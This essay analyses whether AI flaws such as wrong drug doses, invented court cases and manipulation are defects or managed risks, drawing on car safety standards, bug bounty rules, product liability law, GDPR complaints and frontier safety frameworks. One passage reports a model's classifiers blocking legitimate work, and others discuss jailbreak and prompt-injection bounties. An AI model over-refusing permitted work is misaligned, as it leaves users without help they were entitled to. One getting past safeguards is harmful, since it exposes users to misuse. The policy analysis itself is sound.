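Suppose a chatbot tells a parent to give a child 10 ml of a medicine when the right dose is 5 ml. The software ran as written, nobody attacked it, and the company had warned that answers may be wrong. Car engineers, security teams, courts and AI safety teams have rules for deciding whether a maker has to fix a failure or may manage it as a risk. They wrote most of these rules for other products, and the rules classify the wrong dose differently.

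### Malfunctions and insufficiencies in cars

Car makers met this problem early, because a car that brakes by itself can hurt someone even when nothing in it is broken. The international standard ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics, such as a failed chip or a programming error. It assumes the car is safe when everything works as intended. ISO (2022) added ISO 21448 for systems where that assumption may be false.

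One example in ISO 21448 is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. No part has failed, but the system has a functional insufficiency, meaning that its specification left something out or its technical ability is too limited. The sign is the triggering condition, the circumstance that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. The standard also covers insufficiencies in AI-based algorithms. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be called systematic faults, but it treats them separately because they need different measures.

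Neither standard applies to chatbots, but the distinction carries over well. A failed upload that leaves a hospital's assistant without a patient file is a malfunction. If the assistant then answers as though it had read the file, that is a functional insufficiency. So is the wrong dose, which may have been triggered by a question about a medicine that the training text rarely mentions.

ISO 21448 defines intended behaviour as what the developer considers normal, allowing for the inherent limits of the technology, and notes that drivers may expect something else. By this definition, a chatbot developer could class occasional false answers as intended behaviour. But the standard still requires the absence of unreasonable risk, which is risk that people would judge unacceptable in the circumstances by society's moral standards. An inherent flaw falls under a different standard from a broken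 part, but the maker still has to reduce the risk.

Under the standard, developers set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of accidents per kilometre based on traffic statistics. They then assess the remaining risk in both known and unknown situations. For the chatbot, the criterion might be that it makes serious dosing errors no more often than pharmacists do.

Safety engineers generally prefer to remove a hazard by design, then guard against whatever they can't remove, and finally warn people about the rest. ISO 12100, the standard for machinery, explains this order by noting that guards can fail, users can bypass them, and people may not follow instructions. ISO 21448 has its own four groups of measures, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

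| Group of measures | In a car | In a chatbot that answers questions about doses |
|---|---|---|
| Modifying the system | A better camera | Training it to abstain, or connecting it to a database of medicines |
| Restricting the function | Automatic steering on motorways only | No answers about doses for children |
| Handing over authority | Asking the driver to take the wheel | Referring the parent to a pharmacist |
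| Addressing foreseeable misuse | Checking that the driver is watching the road | Asking the parent to compare the answer with the label |

Restricting the function removes the dosing errors but also all the correct answers about children's doses. A database may remove most of the errors while keeping the correct answers, so a developer should try it first.

Misuse in this standard includes trusting the system too much. A driver who falls asleep while the car steers is misusing it, and the maker has to plan for that. But the standard excludes people who intend to cause harm, and attacks on the vehicle's software fall under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. Its approach is therefore useful for hallucination and over-reliance on chatbots, but of little help with a criminal who asks a model for a working exploit.

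### What counts as a vulnerability

Many software companies pay outsiders who report security holes, through programs called bug bounties. To decide which reports to pay for, staff need a narrow definition of a vulnerability. Usually the finder can reproduce the problem, a programmer can fix it, and both can check that it is gone. The 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD met these conditions. The model's wrong dose does not, because it may not recur when somebody repeats the question, and there is no faulty line of code to fix.

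Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as of March 2025, distinguish vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features". For example, an app might let people import their contacts to see which friends use it. A spammer could import a huge number of contacts to build a database of users. Google would not remove the feature, because ordinary users want it, but would expect a limit on the number of look-ups. The risk of abuse is inseparable from the feature's use, but a missing limit is a flaw that someone can report for a reward.

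The same rules exclude hallucinations and other false answers that users get in their own sessions. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Only 48 mentioned AI flaws. Seven mentioned hallucination, and only one of those accepted reports of it. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, were eligible in 3 of 11 cases, and prompt injection in 10 of 14.

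When explaining why they excluded AI flaws from their bounties, eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the problem was hard to reproduce. Only two said they couldn't patch it. GitHub accepted a low risk as a trade-off between security and usability, which comes close to saying that a fix would reduce usability too much for the security gained. Although the numbers are small, a bounty's exclusions seem to be poor evidence of which flaws are inseparable from a model's capabilities.

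In October 2025 Google moved AI flaws into a separate bug bounty programme. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) says people should report unsafe content through the product's feedback button, which also records the model version and the context. Google's safety teams use those details for long-term training of the whole model. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, though Google still wants to hear about them. Google's earlier *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that jailbreaks were excluded because it is hard to tell whether two of them are the same bug, and the company pays only the first person to report each bug.

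OpenAI went further towards paying for reports of model behaviour when it opened a public programme in March 2026 for safety problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The programme accepts prompt injections that hijack another person's assistant, provided the attack works at least half the time. That threshold suits language models better than requiring the same result every time. General jailbreaks remain excluded. Other flaws may qualify if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A wrong drug dose could lead directly to harm. It might have a discrete remedy if the cause were a missing connection to a medicines database, but not if the cause were the model's general tendency to guess.

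OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks in private programmes. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find a single prompt that would get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. In 2026, the company made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. It is paying for failures of its safeguards, not for the discovery that a model knows biology, which is part of what makes the model useful.

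Microsoft rates the severity of security vulnerabilities in its AI systems but classes content problems only as in or out of scope. A prompt injection is critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data without that user clicking anything. The category for false content covers material that someone created with intent to deceive, so an unintentional error about a dose doesn't fit it. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays up to $30,000 for a vulnerability and nothing for a content problem, although researchers can report content problems as "AI derived harm". In February 2025 the company also started paying for vulnerabilities of moderate severity, but not for false answers. The rules for its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, exclude inaccurate content.

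OpenAI and Microsoft pay bounties for reports of some prompt injections, although the National Cyber Security Centre's David C doubts that anyone can eliminate them in current models. The companies judge a report by whether an attacker can reach another person's data or account. They can often block that access, for instance by removing one of the assistant's permissions, without making the model immune to injection.

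A flaw outside a bounty programme can still do serious damage. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 recorded incidents involving AI companies and found that most incidents concerned content safety, while the policies focused on technical vulnerabilities.

### Defective design in American law

A parent whose child was harmed by the wrong dose might sue the developer for selling a defective product. American product liability is mainly state law, but courts often follow the Restatements, summaries of the law written by the American Law Institute, a private body.

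The Restatement (Second) of Torts, whose rule on defective products dates from 1965, makes sellers liable for products that are defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if they took all possible care. A product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. In an example from the official comments, good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous merely because it makes people drunk, but whiskey with a dangerous amount of fusel oil is. Unlike the contamination, drunkenness is inseparable from what buyers want.

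Another comment, comment k, covers "unavoidably unsafe" products, which nobody yet knows how to make safe for their ordinary use. Its main example is the early rabies vaccine, which could cause serious injury. Selling it was justified because untreated rabies kills. Such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives adequate directions and warnings. Courts have applied the comment mostly to drugs, vaccines and medical devices.

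The Restatement (Third), published in 1998, separates three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a shard of glass in a bottled drink. A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A warning defect is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings. A warning generally doesn't excuse a maker from adopting a reasonable, safer design. Safety engineers similarly prefer removing a hazard to warning about it. Not every state follows this version, and some still judge products by what consumers expect.

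A wrong dose given by a model is not a manufacturing defect if every copy of the model has the same weights. The case would depend on whether the developer could reasonably have built a model that made fewer such mistakes. A curve showing the trade-off between wrong and right answers is nearly the evidence a court would need. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini and almost as many right ones. Someone suing over an o4-mini error could offer this as evidence of a better design, but would have to show that the design was reasonably available when OpenAI released o4-mini, about four months before GPT-5.

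Comparing Gemini 4 Argon with GPT-6 Astra would help the parent much less. Argon makes fewer errors but gives fewer right answers, so a court could reasonably find either design acceptable. The verdict might then depend on what the model was used for, since a wrong dose does far more harm than a wrong answer in a quiz.

The parent would first have to establish that product law applies to a chatbot's answers. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over the app's design, but not over the ideas and expressions in it. If other courts draw the same distinction, the parent would have a stronger claim over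 the design that let the chatbot guess than over the dose it gave.

### The new European directive

EU Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It classes software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's design and instructions, its foreseeable uses, and any ability to keep learning after release.

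Claimants do not have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, though evidence of one would help. A better product on the market does not by itself prove that an older one was defective. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the claimant shows that it is likely. This could matter a great deal for language models, since even their developers usually can't trace an answer to particular weights.

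Warnings count for less under the directive than under comment k. According to the directive's preamble, they cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, because the test is what the public at large is entitled to expect. That test also differs from ISO 21448, which lets a developer define intended behaviour partly by the limits of the technology, even if users expect more. Courts have yet to settle whether people are entitled to expect correct doses from a general chatbot.

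A developer can also escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has excluded this defence. This won't help much with hallucination, because developers know that models hallucinate and the defence doesn't cover known defects, even those nobody can cure.

In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case similar to the mushroom case. An Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and injured her skin. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble likewise excludes information from the definition of a product. A chatbot is a harder case because its software composes the advice rather than just delivering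 it.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, with exceptions for professional property and data. It does not cover false statements that only damage someone's reputation, so such cases depend on other laws.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) lists three independent grounds for the decision.

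The court first held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT invented things and that the lawsuit was more recent than the information available to the version he was using (Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, 2025). He recognised within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The judge said that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him about inaccuracies (MLex, *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed*, 2025).

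The court also found no fault by OpenAI. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a product that the company knew would hallucinate. The judge rejected this because it would make a developer liable for every mistake its language model made, however much care the developer took. That would be strict liability, whereas negligence depends on what a reasonably careful publisher would have done. Walters offered no evidence on that point, and he did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. He also failed to show "actual malice", which American law required him to prove as a public figure. It means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

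Under the ruling in Walters v. OpenAI, a developer may accept the risk of hallucination if it takes reasonable care and warns its users. The ruling does not establish that the false accusation against Walters was unavoidable. He lost partly because he never said what else OpenAI should have done, and a claimant with measurements of safer models could make a stronger case.

Goldman thinks the case was too weak to teach much about future ones. He points out that if disclaimers are always a sufficient defense, nobody can win this kind of suit. He also notes that OpenAI largely sets the industry standard the court measured it against, which may suit OpenAI better than smaller companies. Tedone doubts that disclaimers will keep their weight as people come to trust chatbots more. She still expects a similar claim to be hard to win in England, where a claimant has to show serious harm to reputation.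 That is difficult to show when the only reader didn't believe the statement.

### False personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, even if nobody believed the false statement. Organisations must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data. The Austrian privacy group noyb has cited this rule in two complaints about ChatGPT.

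The first complaint, filed with the Austrian regulator in April 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth. ChatGPT kept getting it wrong, and he asked OpenAI to correct or erase it. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date. It could block prompts that contained his name, but this would also block everything else ChatGPT might say about him. That is a very poor tradeoff for removing one false date. Training the model to abstain, or having it look dates up, might work much better.

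Noyb filed the second complaint with the Norwegian regulator in March 2025. It concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, an ordinary Norwegian. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it produced a false story that he had murdered two of his children and was serving 21 years in prison. The story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. Noyb argued that a general disclaimer does not satisfy the duty of accuracy, and asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model.

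These are noyb's arguments, not rulings. Much depends on what counts as a reasonable step, a phrase that allows for the limits of known methods. Whether a model's weights contain personal data is also disputed. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that they don't, in which case the right to correction would apply to a chatbot's outputs but not to the model itself.

The GDPR also treats errors very differently than product law does. Its duty of accuracy covers only personal data, so getting a person's birthday wrong may breach the regulation even though it harms almost nobody, while giving the wrong dose for an unnamed child falls outside that duty.

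### Thresholds for persuasion

Developers of the most advanced models publish frontier safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds and describe what they will do when a model reaches one. Reaching a threshold means that the company should strengthen safeguards or delay release, not that the model is defective. This approach suits skills such as finding security holes, which users want and which grow with general ability.

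Persuasion fits less easily, and three frameworks published within six months of each other in 2025 classed it in three ways:

| Framework | Classification | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | No longer a tracked capability, as it had been in the 2023 version | Rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse |
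| EU code of practice, July 2025 | "Harmful manipulation" is one of four risks that every signatory must assess | Signatories decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and reduce the risk if it is higher |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | "Harmful manipulation" has a critical capability level, under misuse | A model that reaches the level needs further assessment and safeguards |

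OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could do is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits several of these criteria poorly. A campaign of false arguments works gradually, and researchers can measure a change in someone's opinion much more easily than the resulting harm. OpenAI moved persuasion from capability thresholds to rules about use, so its removal from the list of tracked capabilities doesn't mean that the company considers it harmless.

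Google DeepMind's level applies to a model that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The EU code covers the distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers. Both address large-scale manipulation, not the ordinary persuasiveness that a good explanation needs.

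It is hard to say whether current models meet either description. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of AI's effect on political opinions faded within months. Google DeepMind's definition doesn't specify how large a change counts as substantial or how long it has to last, so two companies could disagree about whether the same results meet it.

Neither company's framework sets a separate threshold for hallucination, and the EU code lists it only among propensities. False answers can make a model less dangerous. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the models often gave novices wrong DNA sequences, which are unlikely to have helped them. Reducing hallucination makes a model more useful to a parent asking about a dose, but it may also bring the model closer to a threshold for biological weapons.

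## Whether to treat such flaws as defects or as risks

Suppose a company sells a legal research tool that it knows will sometimes invent a court case. If invented cases are a defect, the company owes its customers a fix, but if they are a risk, it owes only reasonable efforts to keep them rare, and customers have to accept those that remain. Existing rules differ on whether to treat such flaws as defects or risks, and there are serious arguments for both.

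### The argument for managing risks

The case for risk management has two premises and a conclusion:

- Nobody can remove the flaw without giving up too much of the model's usefulness.
- Whether the flaw does harm depends on facts outside the model, such as who is using it and why.
- Most effort should therefore go into limits on use, monitoring, and defences at the places where harm would occur.

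Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued along these lines in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2024. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or file. The email may say only that a deadline is close and the details are attached. The harmful part is in the attachment, which the model never sees. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails at all.

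One could give the model more information about its user. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this would require a lot of personal data, which attackers could then try to steal. They would rather strengthen the defences that already work against human criminals, such as email filters and browsers that block malicious sites. They also think it is easier to detect misuse afterwards than to prevent it request by request, because an investigator can examine hundreds of queries from one account.

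These premises fit exploit writing and persuasion well but hallucination badly. An invented legal case is wrong whoever asks for it, and avoiding the error doesn't require information about a lawyer's motives. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude reliance on flawed legal or medical advice from their argument, and say that studying models makes sense for that problem.

Others have applied similar reasoning to hallucination anyway. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the computability theorems that the goal should change from eliminating hallucination to reducing and managing it. TechRadar's opinion piece *Think AI hallucinations are bad?* tells businesses that errors are "inherent and not a fatal defect". But those theorems don't show how often a model will be wrong in practice, so a business can't use them to decide what error rate to accept.

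The conclusion is also stronger than the premises justify. Even if a model can't prevent every harm, changing it may be the easiest way to prevent some. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply to the 2024 essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example because a model can't tell whether the subject consented. They still think blocking all nudes is worthwhile for developers, since users lose much less than they would if a model refused to write emails. So even when harm depends on context, restricting the model may be a developer's best option if users lose little enough.

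### The argument for calling them defects

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reviews 283 reported failures of AI and other data-driven products from 2012 to 2021. It argues that companies, critics and policymakers tend to assume AI products work, and so go straight to weighing benefits against harms. If a product doesn't work, in the paper's view, there is nothing to weigh and the product should not be on the market.

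"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" begins its list of failures with impossible tasks, such as judging from someone's face whether they are a criminal. No engineer could fix such a product, which is a reason not to sell it. The same reasoning can apply to a flaw that is inseparable from a model's useful capabilities. If nobody can build a chatbot that gives reliable drug doses, perhaps nobody should sell one for that purpose.

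Another argument concerns moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the losses. Suppose a citation check would cost a vendor $100,000 a year and save its customers $1 million in fines and wasted work. If the customers bear those losses, the vendor saves $100,000 by leaving the check out, and calling invented citations "inherent" gives it a respectable reason to do so.

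Several critics have made versions of this objection. Maric (2026) argues that software vendors have long used disclaimers to shift the risk of defects to users, and now release AI products alongside formal arguments that hallucination is unavoidable. Prindle Institute (2026) describes a case in which a court rejected Google's argument that the warning on its AI summaries made users responsible for checking them. In Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), Tim Sanders of the software marketplace G2 says that "accuracy costs money" and that chatbot makers could show users how confident a chatbot is in an answer, but have no real incentive to do so.

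Warnings are also least useful to people who can't easily act on them. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that AI made up. Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. They are also unlikely to subscribe to a paid service that shows which cases courts have overturned.

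Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposals could shift costs too. Their newer essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, recommends investing in resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They see it as an advantage that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies", but somebody still has to pay for it. They list schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems that need better defences, and say the American government has done little so far.

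They defend resilience on the grounds that restricting the best models helps for only a few months, until open-weight models catch up. That is a good reason to build the defences, but it doesn't explain why hospitals should pay for them. In 2024 the two had written that developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of the costs of misuse, though they knew of no legal way to make developers do so.

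The claim that the word "inherent" discourages research has less support. Papers that call hallucination inevitable often ask for more research. Kalai and colleagues proved a lower bound on errors in base models, but they also proposed a way to reduce errors in finished models. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) separates answers that contradict the training data, which developers can in principle correct, from wrong generalisations about cases the data doesn't cover.

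Treating every error as a defect would put the developer at fault for every false statement, and its safest course would then be to make the model decline most difficult questions. Raji and colleagues accept that no model can handle every unusual case perfectly, and they object mainly to failures so basic that the product should never have been released. Many of their examples were systems that hardly worked at all, whereas a chatbot that answers most hard questions correctly clearly has benefits to weigh against its errors.

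### An invented case in a brief and in a novel

LexisNexis advertised its legal research tool as giving "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", according to Magesh and colleagues. If a tool sold on those terms invents a case, that is a defect even under a narrow definition, because the seller specifically promised otherwise.

The error is also easy to catch, because software can look up each citation in the record of published court decisions before the user sees it. Hicks describes a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million on record and flags any it can't find. The service is run by the Free Law Project, the American nonprofit that published her article. According to Engadget's *The AI industry wants models to assist in legal battles*, the legal products that Google and Anthropic introduced in 2026 draw on outside legal databases instead of relying only on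 the model's memory.

A lookup doesn't catch every legal error. In one example from Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI relied on a real abortion case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Commercial services have tracked overruled cases for decades, so a vendor could reasonably have caught this error too. But Hicks notes that somebody has to read a case carefully to see whether it supports the point it is cited for, and that only a lawyer who knows the client can spot a damaging concession. With known methods, these last two kinds of error look more like a remaining risk than a defect.

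Suppose a novelist asks a writing assistant for a courtroom scene, and the assistant has a barrister cite the same invented case. The words could be identical, but the novelist wanted an invention, and an assistant limited to real cases would be worse at its job. This isn't a hallucination by the usual definition, because the assistant doesn't present the case as fact. It would become one if the novelist asked whether the case was real and the assistant said yes.

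*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists a trade-off between creativity and accuracy among the causes of hallucination. It describes the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely words. Raising the temperature makes the text less repetitive but also less accurate. But a company can use a low temperature in its legal tool and a high one in its writing assistant, even if both run on the same model, so this trade-off doesn't excuse errors in the legal tool.

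### Separating the model from the product

A flaw can be judged at two levels. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use "downstream" for the safety of a system in a particular use, such as a self-driving car on certain roads, and "upstream" for concerns about a model that go beyond any one use. A tendency to invent cases may be intrinsic to the model upstream, while downstream a product built on it can catch nearly all the invented cases.

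This works for citations because they can be checked against an independent record of real cases. It can also work when a product needs only part of what the model can do. A bookshop's customer assistant doesn't need to write exploits, so the bookshop loses nothing by blocking them. A company that sells penetration testing can't block them, because exploits are part of what its customers pay for. With an open-weight model, there is no product in which to block exploits until somebody builds one.

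A product can also be defective if it lacks protection against a flaw that nobody can remove from its model. Raji and colleagues give the example of a Nest smoke and carbon monoxide detector that people could silence by waving at it. No sensor can recognise a wave with complete accuracy, and the company found in testing that users could switch off the alarm by accident. It recalled the detector in 2014. The recognition errors were unavoidable, but the company could have designed the detector so that a single error didn't disable the alarm.

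Amazon's facial recognition service shows how a default setting can have the same effect. Raising the threshold for declaring a match generally reduces false matches but increases missed ones, so no setting eliminates both. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested the service at its default threshold, the service wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a threshold of 95% or 99%. But it had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and the advice to raise them was in manuals that users did not read.

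Proofs that hallucination is inevitable can count against a vendor. A vendor that cites one to excuse a case its model invented has admitted it expected such inventions, and it needs to explain what it did about them.

Customers can also misuse a reasonable tool. The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* (2026) reports on a Maryland law firm whose briefs contained inaccurate quotations from cases. The firm's lawyers said they had researched the cases in an ordinary legal database and used AI only to edit the briefs, and that the editing introduced the errors. The firm stopped using the tool on documents with case citations, though it could probably still use it for letters.

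Some flaws are only temporarily inseparable from useful capabilities. Models were notorious for inventing academic references in 2023, but the newest ones almost never do. A company that had classed this flaw as a permanent risk would now be excusing something its competitors had mostly fixed. A company that accepts a flaw should therefore date the decision and review it when methods improve. This matters less for flaws that are inseparable by use, because better training can't remove them.

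### A rule that combines the two

A compromise is to treat any harm above the lowest attainable rate as a defect and the rest as residual risk, the risk that remains after all reasonable measures. On the trade-off curve, H*(U) is the least harm that known methods allow at usefulness U, so a product with usefulness U and harm H has an excess of H − H*(U).

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for example, gave about 19 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Gemini 3 Pro on AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test, without giving fewer right ones. Once Google had shown this was possible, at least that many of the older model's errors counted as excess. A product can therefore become defective under this rule without changing, so companies would need a reasonable time to catch up.

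The rule is harder to apply when one model gives both more right answers and more wrong ones than another. The table shows scores for three models based on their September 2026 results, with one point for each right answer and three different penalties for a wrong one.

| Penalty per wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓ point | 59 | 57 | 49 |
| 1 point | 43 | 44 | 44 |
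| 3 points | −5 | 6 | 30 |

Fable 5.1 is the best of the three for someone who wants ideas and can check them, but by far the worst for someone who needs a drug dose and can't check it. The best attainable rate therefore depends on what the product is for, and somebody has to decide how bad each kind of error is.

A standard for safeguards already works roughly like this. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models against requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The estimated cost of finding a reusable way past a model's safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI published a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use, and it regards any shortfall as fixable.

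FAR.AI found no such bypass for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Frontier-Bench, though, Fable 5's classifiers often interrupted legitimate work, while GPT-5.6 Sol triggered no blocks. If the two models are about equally hard to misuse, many of Fable 5's blocks were unnecessary, and the rule would count them as a defect too. The comparison is only suggestive, because FAR.AI tested a limited set of attacks and the two companies may not try to block the same things.

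A standard based on what competitors already do misses problems that every company neglects. It should therefore also include methods that researchers have shown to work but nobody has adopted. Companies would then dispute whether the results apply to their own models, and that objection would be reasonable for filters tested only on small models.

The rule also leaves open who pays for the residual risk. Even if a maker isn't at fault for an injury, the injured person shouldn't necessarily bear the loss. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* reports that Lloyd's of London launched insurance in May 2025 for businesses that face claims from people harmed by an underperforming AI product. If premiums rise with a product's error rate, its seller has a reason to reduce errors even if they aren't classed as defects.

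### Who would measure the best attainable rate

Developers have the best access to their models, but they may prefer not to know how their models can be misused. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer who tests misuse thoroughly may find that its model helps criminals in ways it can't prevent, and would then have to admit that it released the model anyway. Raji and colleagues note that companies rarely publish the results of internal audits.

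Outsiders have better incentives but less access, because legal AI tools, as Magesh and colleagues note, have much more restrictive conditions of use than AI products in other fields. Public tests can also become unreliable once models have seen the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that accuracy on law questions fell by 19.8 percentage points when the questions were reworded. A company's tool could score close to the best attainable rate on the original questions and do much worse with real clients.

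There isn't yet an agreed way to measure safeguards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, including how often their safeguards block harmless prompts. Without that figure, a model that refused everything would get the best score.

Legal tools could have a shared test sooner, because anyone can check the answers against court records. Hicks describes one that the legal AI company Harvey built from public cases and filings, but Harvey sells the kind of product it is testing. Tests like this also mostly cover federal courts, while the vast majority of American cases are in state courts.

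Court disputes also provide some evidence. Law360's *Attorneys Blame Legal AI Vendors As Hallucinations Increase* reports that lawyers increasingly name the tool they say was involved in an error. Such cases can show that a product has failed, but calculating an error rate also requires knowing how many citations the product got right.
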